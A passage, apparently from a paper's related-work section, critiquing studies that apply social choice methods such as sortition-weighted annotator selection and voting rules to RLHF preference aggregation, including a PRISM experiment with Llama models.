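*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer, with PRISM data and Llama models of one and eight billion parameters. But it changes which annotators count and by how much, and doesn't test an objective designed to satisfy the axioms. For the smaller model, it compared four trained versions and the base model. The version trained on all of PRISM came fourth, ahead of only the base model, so the selection of annotators affected the results in this comparison. The order was the same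 under Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce. But rules are more likely to agree when there are only five models to rank, and agreement on ranking finished models doesn't show that training with those rules would produce similar models.

Wojtowicz and colleagues write that RLHF has poor social choice guarantees but that it is unclear what should replace it. They compare alternatives using people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. They estimate each person's welfare from a linear utility function, so the comparison doesn't show how a language model trained by each method would behave. A direct test of majority axioms would require several labels for each pair of responses, an expense most developers avoid.
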